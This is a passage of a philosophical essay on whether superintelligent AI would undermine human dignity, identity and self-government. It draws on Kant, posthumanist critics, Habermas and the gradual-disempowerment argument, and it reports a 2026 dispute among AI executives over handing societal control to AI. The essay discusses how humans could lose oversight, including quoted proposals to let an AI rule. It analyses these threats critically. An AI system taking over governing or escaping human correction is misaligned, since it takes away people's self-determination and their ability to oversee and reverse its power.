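
Kant even argued that reason is a poor tool for making people happy. If nature had wanted only our happiness, it would have done better to give us instinct, which would have been a much more precise guide. He concluded that reason must have a higher purpose, which is to produce a good will. The argument assumes that nature gives each ability to a creature for the purpose it suits best, which few biologists would now accept. But it shows why a Kantian has little to fear from a machine that is better than we are at finding the way to happiness, because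 Kant had already supposed that instinct could be better at this and didn't think it would make instinct more dignified than reason.

This dignity never depended on being human. Kant writes that the command not to lie is valid "not merely for human beings", because a real moral law must hold for every rational being, so its basis can't lie in human nature or in the circumstances of human life. Angels, Martians or machines would have the same dignity as humans if they could give themselves the law. In *Fundamental Principles*, Kant also considers a being whose reason infallibly determines its will, so that it always does what it recognises as necessary. Humans fall far short of that, but he did not conclude that they lack dignity.

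On this reply, humans in coexistence would keep their dignity however clever the machines became, because that cleverness would not reduce anyone's ability to act on moral principles. In dependence, people might stop using that ability, but a machine could not use it for them. Someone who keeps a promise only because a machine told her to isn't giving herself the law, even if the advice is correct.

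But the reply doesn't help with the loss that Kissinger and Gamburd describe. Learning that she still has dignity won't help a mathematician understand the theorems that now fill her field. The reply also covers less of practical life than it seems to. Kant admits that people need judgement sharpened by experience to apply moral laws to particular cases. A hospital director who knows that she should treat patients fairly may still not know which of two ways of sharing out a scarce drug is fairer, or which will save more lives. A machine could be much better at working out the consequences, and she would again have to decide how far to trust it.

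Anyone who accepts this reply also gives up the claim that humans have a special rank, since a machine with the same dignity as a person would be an equal. That will disappoint people who wanted Kant's ethics to place humans above machines. The reply also doesn't account for the dignity of newborn babies and some people with severe brain damage, who can't give themselves the moral law. A Kantian has to find another reason why they have dignity or deny that they have it, and very few people would accept the denial.

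It is also hard to say whether any machine would qualify. Kant says that an action is morally good only if the agent does it *for the sake of* the moral law, and that conforming to the law isn't enough. A chatbot trained to be honest conforms to the rule against lying, but we can't tell from this alone whether it has made the rule its own. Its training doesn't settle the matter, since parents train their children to be honest too, and we don't conclude that the children can never be honest on principle.

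### Whether the picture of the mind is to blame

Kant separated moral worth from cleverness, and the philosopher Patrizio Lo Presti (2020) does something similar for thought. In *Ethical Consequences of Autonomous AI*, he argues that intelligent machines threaten a particular way of thinking about human beings, but not human value. He blames what he calls the common empiricist picture of the mind, in which humans are intelligent because they are very good at sorting what they perceive into kinds, noticing which things go together, and using ideas to think about things that are absent. A pigeon does much the same, but less well. If that is all intelligence is, a machine that does it as well as a human is our equal, and one that does it better seems to be our superior.

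He contrasts this with what he calls normative rationalism, a view he takes from the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom. On this view, thinking means taking responsibility for what you say and do, under standards that members of a community hold one another to. Suppose a man says it is raining in Rio, but he hasn't looked out of a window there or heard a forecast, and he sees no need to have any reason for saying so. According to normative rationalism, he doesn't really believe it is raining, whatever is happening in his brain.

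Lo Presti uses the example of Dolores, an artificial woman in the television series *Westworld* who comes to choose her own goals. She is in principle no different from us on the empiricist picture, but he argues that she is more like an extremely advanced photocell on the rationalist one, because responding to the world in complicated ways isn't the same as being answerable to shared standards. The rationalist picture therefore removes the threat that the empiricist one created, though Lo Presti doesn't try to prove that the empiricist picture is false.

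This diagnosis explains part of the worry well. Premise (2) is tempting if thinking is a kind of processing, because there is always more processing to do. It is much less tempting if thinking means answering for what you say, since a slow person can do that as fully as a quick one. But the diagnosis doesn't explain everyone's worry. Gamburd is worried because he thinks people should be able to give reasons for their beliefs, which is much closer to the rationalist picture than to the empiricist one.

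Lo Presti also concedes that nothing in principle stops machines from learning to think in the rationalist sense. He adds that humans can't bring this about by treating machines as persons, any more than an owner can make a cat a person by treating it as one. The machines would have to recognise one another as bound by common standards and so become a "we". The ten thousand agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem exchanged 2.7 million messages, but to become a "we" they would also have had to hold one another responsible for what they wrote.

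But it is not clear why machines would have to form their own community. Children learn to give reasons by joining an existing one, whose members correct them and gradually start to take them at their word. If a machine could learn in the same way, it might become one of the beings with whom we exchange reasons. Lo Presti finds some comfort in this, because we could at least argue with such a machine, whereas we could only shut down one that couldn't reason about its goals. But he admits that human communities with different standards have not always treated each other well, even though they could argue with each other.

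## The posthumanist objection: the threatened self was never everyone's

Kissinger and Gamburd both fear for the self-governing reasoner of the Enlightenment. Posthumanists think this reasoner is only one picture of a human being, which fitted some people much better than others. If so, premise (1) is false when F is self-governing reason, and machines could end that picture without taking away anything all humans share.

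### Foucault on the invention of "man"

The French philosopher Michel Foucault ended *The Order of Things* (1966) by calling man "an invention of recent date", and perhaps one nearing its end. He meant humans as a subject of scientific knowledge, not the species. Around the end of the eighteenth century, biology, economics and the study of language began to treat humans as both the investigators and the thing investigated. Foucault thought no earlier system of knowledge had a place for a being with both roles.

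Foucault wrote that if the arrangement of knowledge that produced the figure of man crumbled, man would disappear "like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea". He said that nobody yet knew what sort of event might cause that collapse.

Superintelligence could be such an event, although Foucault didn't predict it. If machines did all the research on human bodies, economies and languages, people would still be studied but would no longer do the studying. That would end a role in the sciences that, on Foucault's account, nobody had in 1700. But judging for oneself is much older. A medieval shepherd did it when he decided that his priest was lying to him.

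### Hayles on bodies and information

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles brought computers into the argument in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). She wrote that the posthuman signals the end of "a certain conception of the human", not of humanity. That conception, she argued, applied at best to the few people with enough wealth, power and leisure to think of themselves as autonomous beings exercising their will through individual choice.

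Hayles took her account of this conception from the political theorist C. B. Macpherson. He found in Hobbes and Locke an individual who owns himself and owes society nothing for his abilities. Such a person can sell his labour for wages because he already owns it. Macpherson objected that market societies produced this self-owner, and that people in them then imagined he had existed before markets.

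A person with an unaltered body is posthuman in Hayles's sense if she sees herself as a collection of processes with no single owner in charge. Hayles caught herself saying that her "sleep agent" wanted to rest while her "food agent" wanted her to go to the store.

Her book began with Moravec's robot surgeon, a prospect he found hopeful and she found nightmarish. She wondered how someone as intelligent as he was could believe that a mind would stay the same in a completely different medium.

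She traced the belief to the 1940s and 1950s, when Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener defined information separately from whatever carries it. The same message can travel by wire or on paper. This made it easy to think of a person as a message too, and Wiener proposed that telegraphing a human being was theoretically possible. Turing's test for thinking machines also left out the body, because the judge sees only typed words.

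Hayles thinks that people who want to upload their minds are taking the liberal self to its extreme, though they often see themselves as leaving it behind. Writers described this self as having a body but seldom as *being* one. This made it easy to present as universal, since sex and race are features of bodies. Moravec's patient, who chooses immortality through technology, is the same self-owner with greater powers. Hayles dreaded a culture of people who "regard their bodies as fashion accessories rather than the ground of being". She hoped for one that would use information technology while accepting that people die and depend on a material world.

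Hayles is right that bodies shape minds. Hunger, tiredness and fear affect what people think about, and an uploaded mind without them might soon become very strange. But a defender of uploading could propose giving the mind a simulated body that gets hungry and tired. Hayles would then need to explain what flesh can do that the simulation can't. Her criticism is a strong objection to the assumption that uploading would leave a person unchanged, but a much weaker one to the possibility that the person could survive in some altered form.

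### Who sat for the portrait

The Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter extended the charge of exclusion back to the Renaissance in a 2003 essay, *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom*. She argued that Europeans mistook one Western, middle-class conception of the human, which she called "Man", for humanity itself. In the Renaissance, Man was the rational citizen, and colonisers described the peoples of the Americas and enslaved Africans as lacking reason. By the nineteenth century, Man was the winner in a struggle for survival and wealth, and the losers were the poor and the colonised, who included many of the same peoples.

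The philosopher Rosi Braidotti makes a similar case in *The Posthuman* (2013), using Leonardo da Vinci's drawing of a well-proportioned man inside a circle and a square. She argues that the supposedly universal human was male, white, European and able-bodied, and that everyone else counted as a lesser version. She remarks that not all of us can be sure we have always been human. There is plenty of historical evidence for her argument. For example, French revolutionaries declared the rights of man in 1789, but France didn't grant women the vote until 1944.

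Wynter and Braidotti both want to keep talking about people. Wynter wants a wider account of the human as a species that lives by the stories it tells about itself, including stories about who counts as human. Braidotti wants to describe people through their ties to other animals, the Earth and machines.

When Kissinger and his co-authors ask what "we" are if AI thinks, Wynter could reply by asking whom "we" includes. A woman in 1850 heard all her life that men reasoned better than she did, and almost no university would admit her. She lived among supposed intellectual superiors without wondering whether she was still human. Her case suggests that an identity can survive being ranked second in reasoning. But it is an imperfect guide to life with superintelligence because the ranking she lived under was false, so she could hope to disprove it, as her descendants did.

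### Autonomy that depends on other people

Feminist philosophers have tried to revise the idea of autonomy so that it doesn't depend on self-ownership. The legal theorist Jennifer Nedelsky argued in *Reconceiving Autonomy* (1989) that people become autonomous through relationships with parents, teachers and friends, not through isolation. This approach is usually called relational autonomy, after Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000).

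The modest version is about what causes autonomy. A girl learns to make up her own mind because adults ask for her opinion and take the answer seriously. Once she has learned, her autonomy is a fact about her. Few followers of Kant would need to deny this.

The philosopher Marina Oshana defends a stronger version, in which a person's relations with others are part of what autonomy is. On her view, a contented wife isn't autonomous if her husband could forbid her to work, travel or see her friends. His power to overrule her is enough, even if he never uses it and however carefully she has thought about her life.

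The two versions have different implications for superintelligence. On the modest version, people could live under very powerful machines and remain autonomous, provided that they still had the friendships and schooling that teach people to judge. On Oshana's, they would lose their autonomy as soon as the machines could overrule them, even if the machines were kind and never did so. On either version, a machine that was only more intelligent than people would not threaten their autonomy. The repair therefore removes the worry about being outthought but leaves a worry about power, which the old picture of a self-sufficient reasoner obscured.

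### Already posthuman

A recent statement of the objection is more sweeping. In *We Are Already Post-Human*, Gardels (2026) asks what "human" means in the worldwide debate about whether humans can control AI. He reports Hayles's view, from her 2025 book *Bacteria to AI*, that the autonomous individual with rational free will has *never* existed. In her view, humans have always depended on a web of other things, such as the gut bacteria they would die without.

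The anthropologist Abou Farman (2020) likewise observes in *human* that creatures and devices, from bacteria to pacemakers, now live and work inside what people once imagined as a self enclosed by its skin.

According to Gardels, Hayles thinks the idea of a self-enclosed human is even less true today, because chips and routers control so much of the information people live by. If they all failed, nobody could fly planes, run the stock market or get food to the shops. She calls these combinations of people and machines "cognitive assemblages". Gardels also cites Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Wired, who thinks humans and machines are already fusing, but too gradually for those involved to see it clearly.

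These facts are true and important, but they refute a claim that hardly anyone made, that the human body can function unaided. Kant claimed instead that people could ask whether a principle was one everybody could act on. A woman who relies on gut bacteria to help digest her food can still do that, because needing something in order to live doesn't mean letting it make your decisions.

Hayles's idea of cognition blurs this difference. In *The end of being human*, she describes cognition as the ability to sense information, interpret it and act in context, and calls computational media the first technologies to have it. Her framework covers the cognitive capacities of all life forms, as Damiani notes in *When We Became Posthuman*, an interview with her. A bacterium swimming towards sugar would therefore have cognition. Biologists may find this definition useful, but we can't infer whether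 bacteria and routers share our moral judgement from the fact that they share cognition in this sense.

Hayles had a better example in 1999, from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation on large ships. When a navy vessel's steering system failed, the crew had to work out their position with charts and pocket calculators. They settled into a good way of dividing up the calculation before any of them realised it. Hayles concludes that people have shared their thinking with tools and with one another for thousands of years, so a partnership with intelligent machines would continue an old practice.

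But the crew decided where to go, and the calculators only helped them get there. In the dependence scenario, the machines would also choose the destination. Calling both arrangements "partnership" hides the change that worries people.

Hayles answers this in discussing the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who argued that people must never hand judgement over to computers, even if computers judge well. She thinks his alarm comes from treating conscious agency as the essence of being human. In the posthuman view, consciousness was never in control, and the autonomous will is a story people tell themselves afterwards.

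Suppose Hayles is right that much of what people do has causes they don't notice. A judge might, for instance, give harsher sentences when she is hungry and sincerely deny it. That would be a good reason to make sure she eats before sentencing and to have a second judge review her decisions, but it wouldn't follow that we should be indifferent between her and a machine. People can have less control than they think and still have some to lose, and Hayles herself wants to find a place for agency and choice in the posthuman view.

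### Whether the history discredits the idea

The claim that the Enlightenment's conception "applied" only to a few people could mean that only a few were able to govern themselves or that only a few were allowed to.

The first claim is false. An enslaved man who secretly learned to read and planned his escape was using his own reason with great courage, whatever his owner believed about him. The conception described him, and the injustice was that others refused to admit it.

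The second claim is true, but it is a poor objection to the idea. Women who campaigned for the vote wanted it because they could see what it did for the people who had it, and they didn't conclude from their exclusion that voting was worthless. Similarly, a young woman who is the first in her family able to choose her own work has good reason to care if machines are about to make such choices pointless, even though her grandmother never had them.

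History can still give us reason to suspect a concept's content, as well as whom people applied it to. A man whose wife cooks his meals and whose servants wash his clothes can easily believe that he owes nothing to anybody. The philosophers who believed this failed to notice other people's work, and the belief was false even of them. So the posthumanist has a strong case against self-sufficiency but a weak one against judging for oneself. Descartes combined the two, but the relational accounts show that we can separate them.

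### What the critics borrow

Humanism is also broader than its critics often suppose. The philosopher David Rose, in *The discipline and the normative deficit*, complains that Hayles equates it with Macpherson's market individualist, who owns himself. Humanism began as a programme of education in Renaissance Italy, and Rose reads its early writers as believing that poetry, more than reason, raised people above the animals. Refuting the idea that people own themselves does not refute most of this tradition.

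Rose mainly objects that posthumanists depend on values they claim to have left behind. They condemn the old picture for serving oppression and inequality. But liberty, equality and respect for other people's autonomy are humanist values, so anyone who rejects humanism entirely needs another reason to object. In *The Posthuman*, Braidotti readily admits that anti-humanists often end up defending humanist ideals, and names freedom as her own favourite. In another essay, *Post-Anthropocene Humanism*, Gardels also credits humanism with the individual freedoms of open societies.

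Posthumanists might try to do without a universal idea of the human by condemning exclusion because it causes suffering. That standard would be universal in a different way, since it would cover animals and perhaps machines. It explains well why whipping a slave is wrong, but not what would be wrong with keeping slaves who were comfortable and content. To explain that, we need the idea that people have a claim to run their own lives. The claim need not belong only to humans, but the critic of slavery has to say that every slave had it.

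Jan Rehmann attacks posthumanism from the political left in *'Like a Face Drawn in the Sand at the Edge of the Sea'* (Historical Materialism, 2026). He traces anti-humanist thought from Foucault and his teacher Louis Althusser to present-day posthumanism, and argues that the acting person disappears at every stage. He argues that responsibility disappears too, just when people need it to resist ecological catastrophe and what he considers a fascist form of transhumanism.

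A bank whose AI software unfairly refuses a loan might say that an assemblage of programmers, data and machines made the decision, so no one in particular is to blame. The theory of distributed thinking doesn't force anyone to accept this excuse. The thinking on Hutchins's ship was spread across the crew and their instruments, but the navy could still have held the captain responsible if the ship had run aground.

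Rose takes a middle position, drawn from Hegel. He agrees with the posthumanists that the modern self is a historical product. Institutions such as property law and schools treat people as individuals who choose, and people come to see themselves that way. Sanitation, health services and education did more for equality than philosophical argument. But Rose doesn't think the self is an illusion just because people made it. He wants to discard the idea of the self as an isolated owner and keep the idea of a person who can live authentically and resist superstition. He warns that if we discard both, older kinds of oppression may return.

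In one respect, this makes the threat from machines more serious than it would be on Kant's view. A capacity for self-government that every rational being had by nature would be hard to lose, but one that institutions sustain can be lost if they stop sustaining it. Children whose schools, and later their employers, never asked them to decide anything because a machine always decided better might not come to think of themselves as people who decide. So Rose thinks it matters whether the new technologies belong to the public or to private companies.

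His own position has a difficulty, because he needs a way to tell which parts of the modern self are worth keeping. A Hegelian will say that we learn this from history, by seeing which self-understandings freed people and which held them down. Wynter could fairly ask who gets to write that history, but she would be asking for a better account of human freedom, which Rose also wants.

### When people are lost, and not a concept

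In the replacement scenario there are no humans left to revise their self-image. Hayles saw that "posthuman" could have this "more disturbingly literal sense", in which intelligent machines displace humans as the dominant form of life. She replied that it isn't the only sense, and that human bodies carry an evolutionary history machines don't share, which limits how seamlessly the two can join. She thought this made the prospect less apocalyptic but didn't remove all the terror.

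The reply works against merger but not against replacement. Horses and tractors have very different bodies and evolutionary histories, but farmers replaced horses with tractors.

Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, says that the story of technology turning humans into posthumans, or AI replacing them, is transhumanism. He is right that posthumanist critics shouldn't have to answer for Moravec's hopes. But classifying the story as transhumanist doesn't make what it describes any less likely, or any less bad for the people affected.

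Hayles's argument makes replacement look worse. The guest at Faggella's symposium who expected the human spirit to live on in AI was treating humanity as information that could be moved to a new container, an idea Hayles's book argues against throughout. If being human means living in a human body, even machines that had read everything people ever wrote would not carry on human life.

*Posthumanism, Transhumanism, and What it Actually Means to Be "Human"*, an extract from the humanist writer Sarah Bakewell's 2023 book *Humanly Possible*, uses "posthumanists" for people who look forward to a world with far fewer humans or none. Her example is the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, founded in 1991, which asks people to stop having children for the Earth's sake. Hayles is not a posthumanist in this sense, so Bakewell's criticism doesn't apply to her, but it does apply to anyone who goes from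 giving up a concept of the human to accepting the loss of humans themselves.

Bakewell thinks these posthumanists and the transhumanists are opposites who agree on one thing, that humanity as it is now should be left behind. As a young reader, she loved the end of Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* (1953), in which the last human children dissolve into a cosmic mind and the Earth vanishes. Now she finds that ending disappointing, and it makes her mourn what has gone, including Petrarch's impatience, Hume's games of backgammon and a recipe for grilled eel.

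Nothing on her list requires anyone to be self-sufficient or the best reasoner in the world. Shannon Vallor, who also wants a renewed humanism, could accept the list, and so could Hayles. Bakewell bases humanist ethics on relationships with other people and other creatures, which is close to what the feminist critics wanted.

She also recalls the novelist Vasily Grossman, who wrote that when a person dies, the world built up in their consciousness dies too, with its stars, flowers and bread. Grossman was writing about ordinary people. Many of them would never have met the Enlightenment's standard of an autonomous individual, but they would lose just as much as those who did.

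## Whether humans would remain authors of their own history

Someone who relies on other people for nearly everything can still want to run her own life. Self-government depends on who makes the decisions. A prisoner may reason as well as anyone, yet his guards decide when he eats and where he sleeps. Machines could likewise make decisions for individuals or for humanity as a whole while leaving everyone's ability to reason intact.

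### Kant on immaturity

In his 1784 essay "What Is Enlightenment?", Kant defined enlightenment as people's escape from self-imposed immaturity. By immaturity he meant the inability to use your own understanding without someone else's guidance. It is self-imposed when you have enough understanding but lack the courage or energy to use it.

Kant admitted that immaturity is comfortable. If I can rely on a book for my understanding, a pastor for my conscience and a doctor for my diet, he wrote, I needn't make any effort as long as I can pay. He also blamed the guardians who encourage this habit, comparing them to people who keep a child in a walking frame and warn her that walking alone is dangerous, although she would learn after a few falls.

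In "What Is Enlightenment?", Kant criticized people who could judge for themselves but didn't bother, and relied instead on a book, a pastor or a doctor. He had no objection to books or doctors themselves. A chatbot can now fill all three roles. One person can ask it to explain a novel, tell her whether to forgive her sister, and plan her meals.

That makes Kant's essay hard to apply to superintelligence. If a question is beyond me, I am not being lazy or cowardly when I let something wiser answer it, so my immaturity isn't self-imposed. It is more like a child's. Kant's word for immaturity, *Unmündigkeit*, is also the German legal term for being a minor, and nobody blames children for being minors. Children grow up, but people living beside a superintelligence might remain minors for good. Kant has no advice for them, because he assumed that the guardians were no wiser by nature than the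 people they guarded.

### When relying on a wiser machine is good sense

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that someone should follow an authority if doing so would help her act on the reasons that already apply to her better than relying on her own judgement would. A woman with a nut allergy, for example, already has reason to avoid nuts, so she does well to trust a reliable label. Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly. Even if a machine could arrange longer-lasting marriages than people do, most people would still want to choose whom to marry.

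Even where Raz's test favours the machine, someone can trust it in better and worse ways. It is sensible for a driver to follow her satellite navigation down an unfamiliar road if she would notice when it no longer deserved her trust. A driver who follows it into a lake has stopped judging whether to trust it.

People could monitor a superintelligence this way on only some questions. Anyone can count the crashes of self-driving cars. Advice on how to raise children or reform a constitution is much harder to check, because the results take decades and people disagree about what a good result would be. People could consult a second machine, but it might make the same mistakes as the first if both learned from the same data. Relying on a machine for such questions could still turn out well, but people would have little way of knowing whether it had.

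### Habermas on being the author of a life

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas connected self-government with identity in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). The book concerns genetic intervention, especially by parents who might one day select their children's talents. Habermas feared that such intervention would damage what he called the "ethical self-understanding of the species", meaning people's view of themselves as undivided authors of their own lives and as one another's equals. He thought ordinary morality depends on this view.

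If parents choose genes for musical talent and their daughter becomes a violinist, she may wonder whether the ambition is hers. If she hates music, she still has to live in a body that carries their plan. Although parents also shape children by raising them, a teenager can argue with her parents and reject what they taught her, but she can't reject her genes. Habermas thought this also made her unequal to her parents, since they had made a decision about her that she could never reverse or make about them. He accepted interventions against serious disease, because we can presume that the child would agree.

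An obvious objection is that nobody chooses her own genes. A girl whose parents picked her musical talent is as free to ignore it as a girl who inherited it by luck. Habermas replied that the difference lies in another person's intention. That would surely trouble some people, but others wouldn't mind. His argument therefore shows only that people might come to *see* themselves as less free, not that they would be less free.

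Habermas's argument applies only partly to machines. A machine that steers people through suggestions doesn't alter their bodies, so its influence seems to belong with upbringing, which he accepted. A man whose AI system talked him into studying law can look back at thirty and decide it was bad advice.

But Habermas accepted upbringing because children can eventually challenge it. An AI tutor might choose a girl's books, suggest her friends and help her interpret her feelings from the age of three. If she never notices this influence, or if the tutor also formed the standards she would judge it by, she is in much the same position as the reluctant violinist. The merger scenario comes even closer, because a brain implant that parents had fitted in infancy would be almost exactly Habermas's case.

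His worry about equality applies here to the company that chose the tutor's aims, rather than to the tutor, which isn't the girl's parent or fellow citizen. The company would have roughly the same relation to her as the gene-selecting parents had to their daughter, and it would have that relation to millions of other children too.

None of this makes self-government part of what a human being *is*. A medieval serf needed his lord's permission to leave the manor, but he was still human and knew who he was. So premise (1) is false if it means that human identity consists in self-government, but much more plausible if it means only that many modern people's self-conception depends on it. That self-conception could survive in coexistence, because machines that outthink people without steering them take no decisions away, but it is in real danger in dependence.

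### How people could lose their influence without anyone taking it

Humans have been authors of their own history only in a modest sense, and they could lose even this limited role. Nobody planned the adoption of farming or the Industrial Revolution, but both came about through the choices of people pursuing human purposes. People have also sometimes corrected their course together, as when governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

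*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans might lose control of their own history without a machine rebellion, or even a sudden jump in what AI can do. It argues that institutions serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because economies, states and cultures have needed people to function. A government that needs workers to tax and soldiers to fight has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, whatever its leaders think of them.

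The need for people shrinks when machines do the work better or more cheaply. A firm that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't, so managers who accept the change eventually replace those who resist it. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. People might try to use politics to protect their place in the economy, but companies that profit from replacing them could spend some of their growing wealth on changing laws and public opinion, which would bring them more wealth and influence. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible.

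This process would leave people with very little influence even if no one were lazy or cowardly in Kant's sense and every manager and minister had a good reason for each decision to use a machine.

Some evidence supports the part of the argument about the state. Some political scientists think that rulers who live on oil money find it easier to ignore their citizens, because they don't depend on their taxes. Norway, the best-known exception, was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it still is one. Retired people also do little of a country's work, yet politicians court them because they vote. So institutions that people build while their work is still needed may last after it no longer is. But in Norway, people still do the lobbying, write the newspaper columns, and staff the police, the courts and the army. Rulers would find it much easier to ignore citizens if machines did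 all of these jobs.

Other writers doubt that the process will go so far, or so fast. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi deny that even human-level AI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy", and they trace much of the current debate to the science fiction of the 1990s. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said at Harvard in October 2026 that if people who expected AI to displace humans had heard five or ten years ago what today's systems can do, they would probably have predicted much higher unemployment. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he also admitted he could be wrong. He said that if companies run by AI began to beat human ones, many basic tenets of liberalism might "have to go out the window".

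Ball is right that events moved more slowly than predicted. But the process Kulveit and colleagues describe does not fully begin until machines can replace people in most jobs at a competitive price, so slow displacement before then is weak evidence against it.

### The dispute of November 2026

Some people would hand over control on purpose. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines "handoverism" as the belief that humanity should give control to an all-powerful AI, which would decide the future of the species.

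Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, on 25 November 2026, that a consensus had formed among some Anthropic employees. According to people familiar with the company's internal discussions, these employees think that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars. They argue that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. In their view, refusing to hand over control to AI likewise becomes irrational, or even unethical, once it is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters.

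For cars this is a strong argument, and it would be callous to let people die on the roads so that humans can keep driving. But the passenger still chooses where to go, and nearly everyone agrees on what a bad journey is. There is no such agreement about how to share out wealth or when to go to war, so a machine can't have a safety record on these questions that everyone would accept.

Executives at other companies had already spoken against a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

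Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Axios the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes his view that neither efficiency nor security is worth the loss of "legitimacy or self-determination". Castro writes that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority could decide things more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination.

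Amodei's main point was that AI governing society is different from AI completing a task. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he too called handing over governance "a terrible idea". He described his view as mixed on tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole piece of software. He thought more automation would often be good and would save lives, but some uses might have to slow down or stop so that people could adjust to losing jobs. He also thought AI building the next generation of AI with too little supervision might need limits.

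The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that the post didn't address Amodei's earlier remarks, several of which Mills had listed. In February, Amodei had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay, he had described one possible economy in which AI systems share out resources according to what *they* think makes sense to reward in humans. Axios stood by its report. Williams thinks readers could reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from plainer statements by other leaders at Anthropic.

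The life-critical cases fit Amodei's distinction well enough, since performing an operation is a task. The essay is harder to reconcile with it because sharing out resources is a large part of what governments do, but he offered that idea as one possibility and said human values could guide the system. He had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions, which is close to Raz's exception. Mowshowitz (2026), a critic of AI companies' plans in general, found in *Being Against Handoverism* that the reply matched Amodei's other public statements.

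Amodei accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kinds of products, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed. The charge had some force, since OpenAI was also selling systems that work on their own. But five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. That is a real proposal, though it would not restrict OpenAI until somebody adopted it.

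The executives agree, at least in public, that nobody should hand over government to machines, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their institutions even if everyone opposed it. Ball says the industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will end up running companies and governments. People hold this view, he says, because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. His essay *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), which has the same title as the lecture, presents his own view and not his employer's. One example is the researcher in Teslo (2026), *Handing over humanity*, who was building AI at a large company. He told Teslo that being ruled by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he couldn't see any other option once superintelligence existed.

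### What people would have to hand over

Amodei's distinction is sound but hard to apply, because governing consists largely of tasks. Suppose a finance minister gives an AI a new task each year, first forecasting tax revenue, then drafting the budget, then judging whether the last budget worked. If parliament then approves a budget that no human can assess, the AI is doing most of the governing, though nobody decided that it should.

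Counting the decisions AI makes doesn't show whether humans still direct their own history, either. Mowshowitz points out that AI already makes some decisions for us, including those in the programming session he had running as he wrote. Voters leave interest rates to central banks, yet we still consider them self-governing because the legislature sets the bank's aims, the public can see whether prices are rising, and a new law can take the power back.

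In the dependence scenario, all of this could fail. People might even hand over the choice of aims. The blogger Scott Alexander, whose essay Teslo quotes, would prefer to let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. He suggests asking it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

People could also keep the aims but lose the ability to tell whether the machines were serving them. In July 2025, Altman described a future in which society relies on AI systems it can't really understand and can "veer off in a sort of strange direction" without malice from anyone (The Washington Times, 2025). Castro quotes a similar fear from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who imagines that within twenty years no human will understand finance, politics or science. Elections could continue in such a world, but voters would not know which policies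 had caused their troubles.

Finally, they might be unable to take the power back. A town that sends all its patients to a machine has the right to return to human doctors, but it can't use that right once the last doctor has retired and nobody has trained another. AI development may be heading this way. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September. Engineers who can still review and reject that code remain in charge, but they would lose control if it became too complex to follow.

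Humanity would stop governing itself once it could no longer change course, no matter how many decisions people still made. According to Mills, Elon Musk expects superintelligence to make humans "like pet Labradors". A pet Labrador makes small choices, such as which stick to chase, but it can't choose to live somewhere else.

### Whether people could freely choose to hand over control

A supporter of handover can reply that free people may do what they like with their freedom. If humanity voted to let a wise machine rule, the vote would be an act of self-government, and overruling it would deny people their say. Similarly, Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and he was still following his own plan while he was tied up.

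But Ulysses expected his men to untie him once the ship had passed. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill discussed a closer case, a man who sells himself into slavery. Mill thought the law should not enforce the sale, because we usually let people decide for themselves out of respect for their liberty, and this man would be using his liberty to give it up. A permanent handover would be like the sale. Humanity might choose it by vote, but would not govern itself afterward.

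Kant also argued in his essay that a contract among clergymen to keep a fixed creed forever and impose it on the people would be void, even if parliaments and peace treaties confirmed it. He thought a person may put off his own enlightenment for a while, but one generation may not prevent the next from correcting its mistakes. People born after a handover would be in the position of that next generation. Like the daughter in Habermas's argument, they would have to live with a decision they could neither answer nor undo.

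Constitutions also bind people who never voted for them, and some contain clauses that are very hard to remove. Germany's forbids any amendment that would weaken its protection of human dignity. But such clauses restrict what a government may do to its citizens, and Germans could still adopt a new constitution. Similarly, people might reasonably set up a machine that permanently stopped anyone from releasing engineered plagues. That would rule out one terrible option and leave the rest of politics to them, whereas Alexander's proposal would leave them only the choices the machine allowed.

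If people could cancel a handover to a machine, a dictator might cancel it too, so a supporter could argue that only a permanent handover would keep everybody safe. This is the best reason for permanence, and it would be a good one if people could be certain that the machine was benevolent. Teslo doubts that they ever could be. If they misjudged the machine, they would have no way to reverse a permanent handover.

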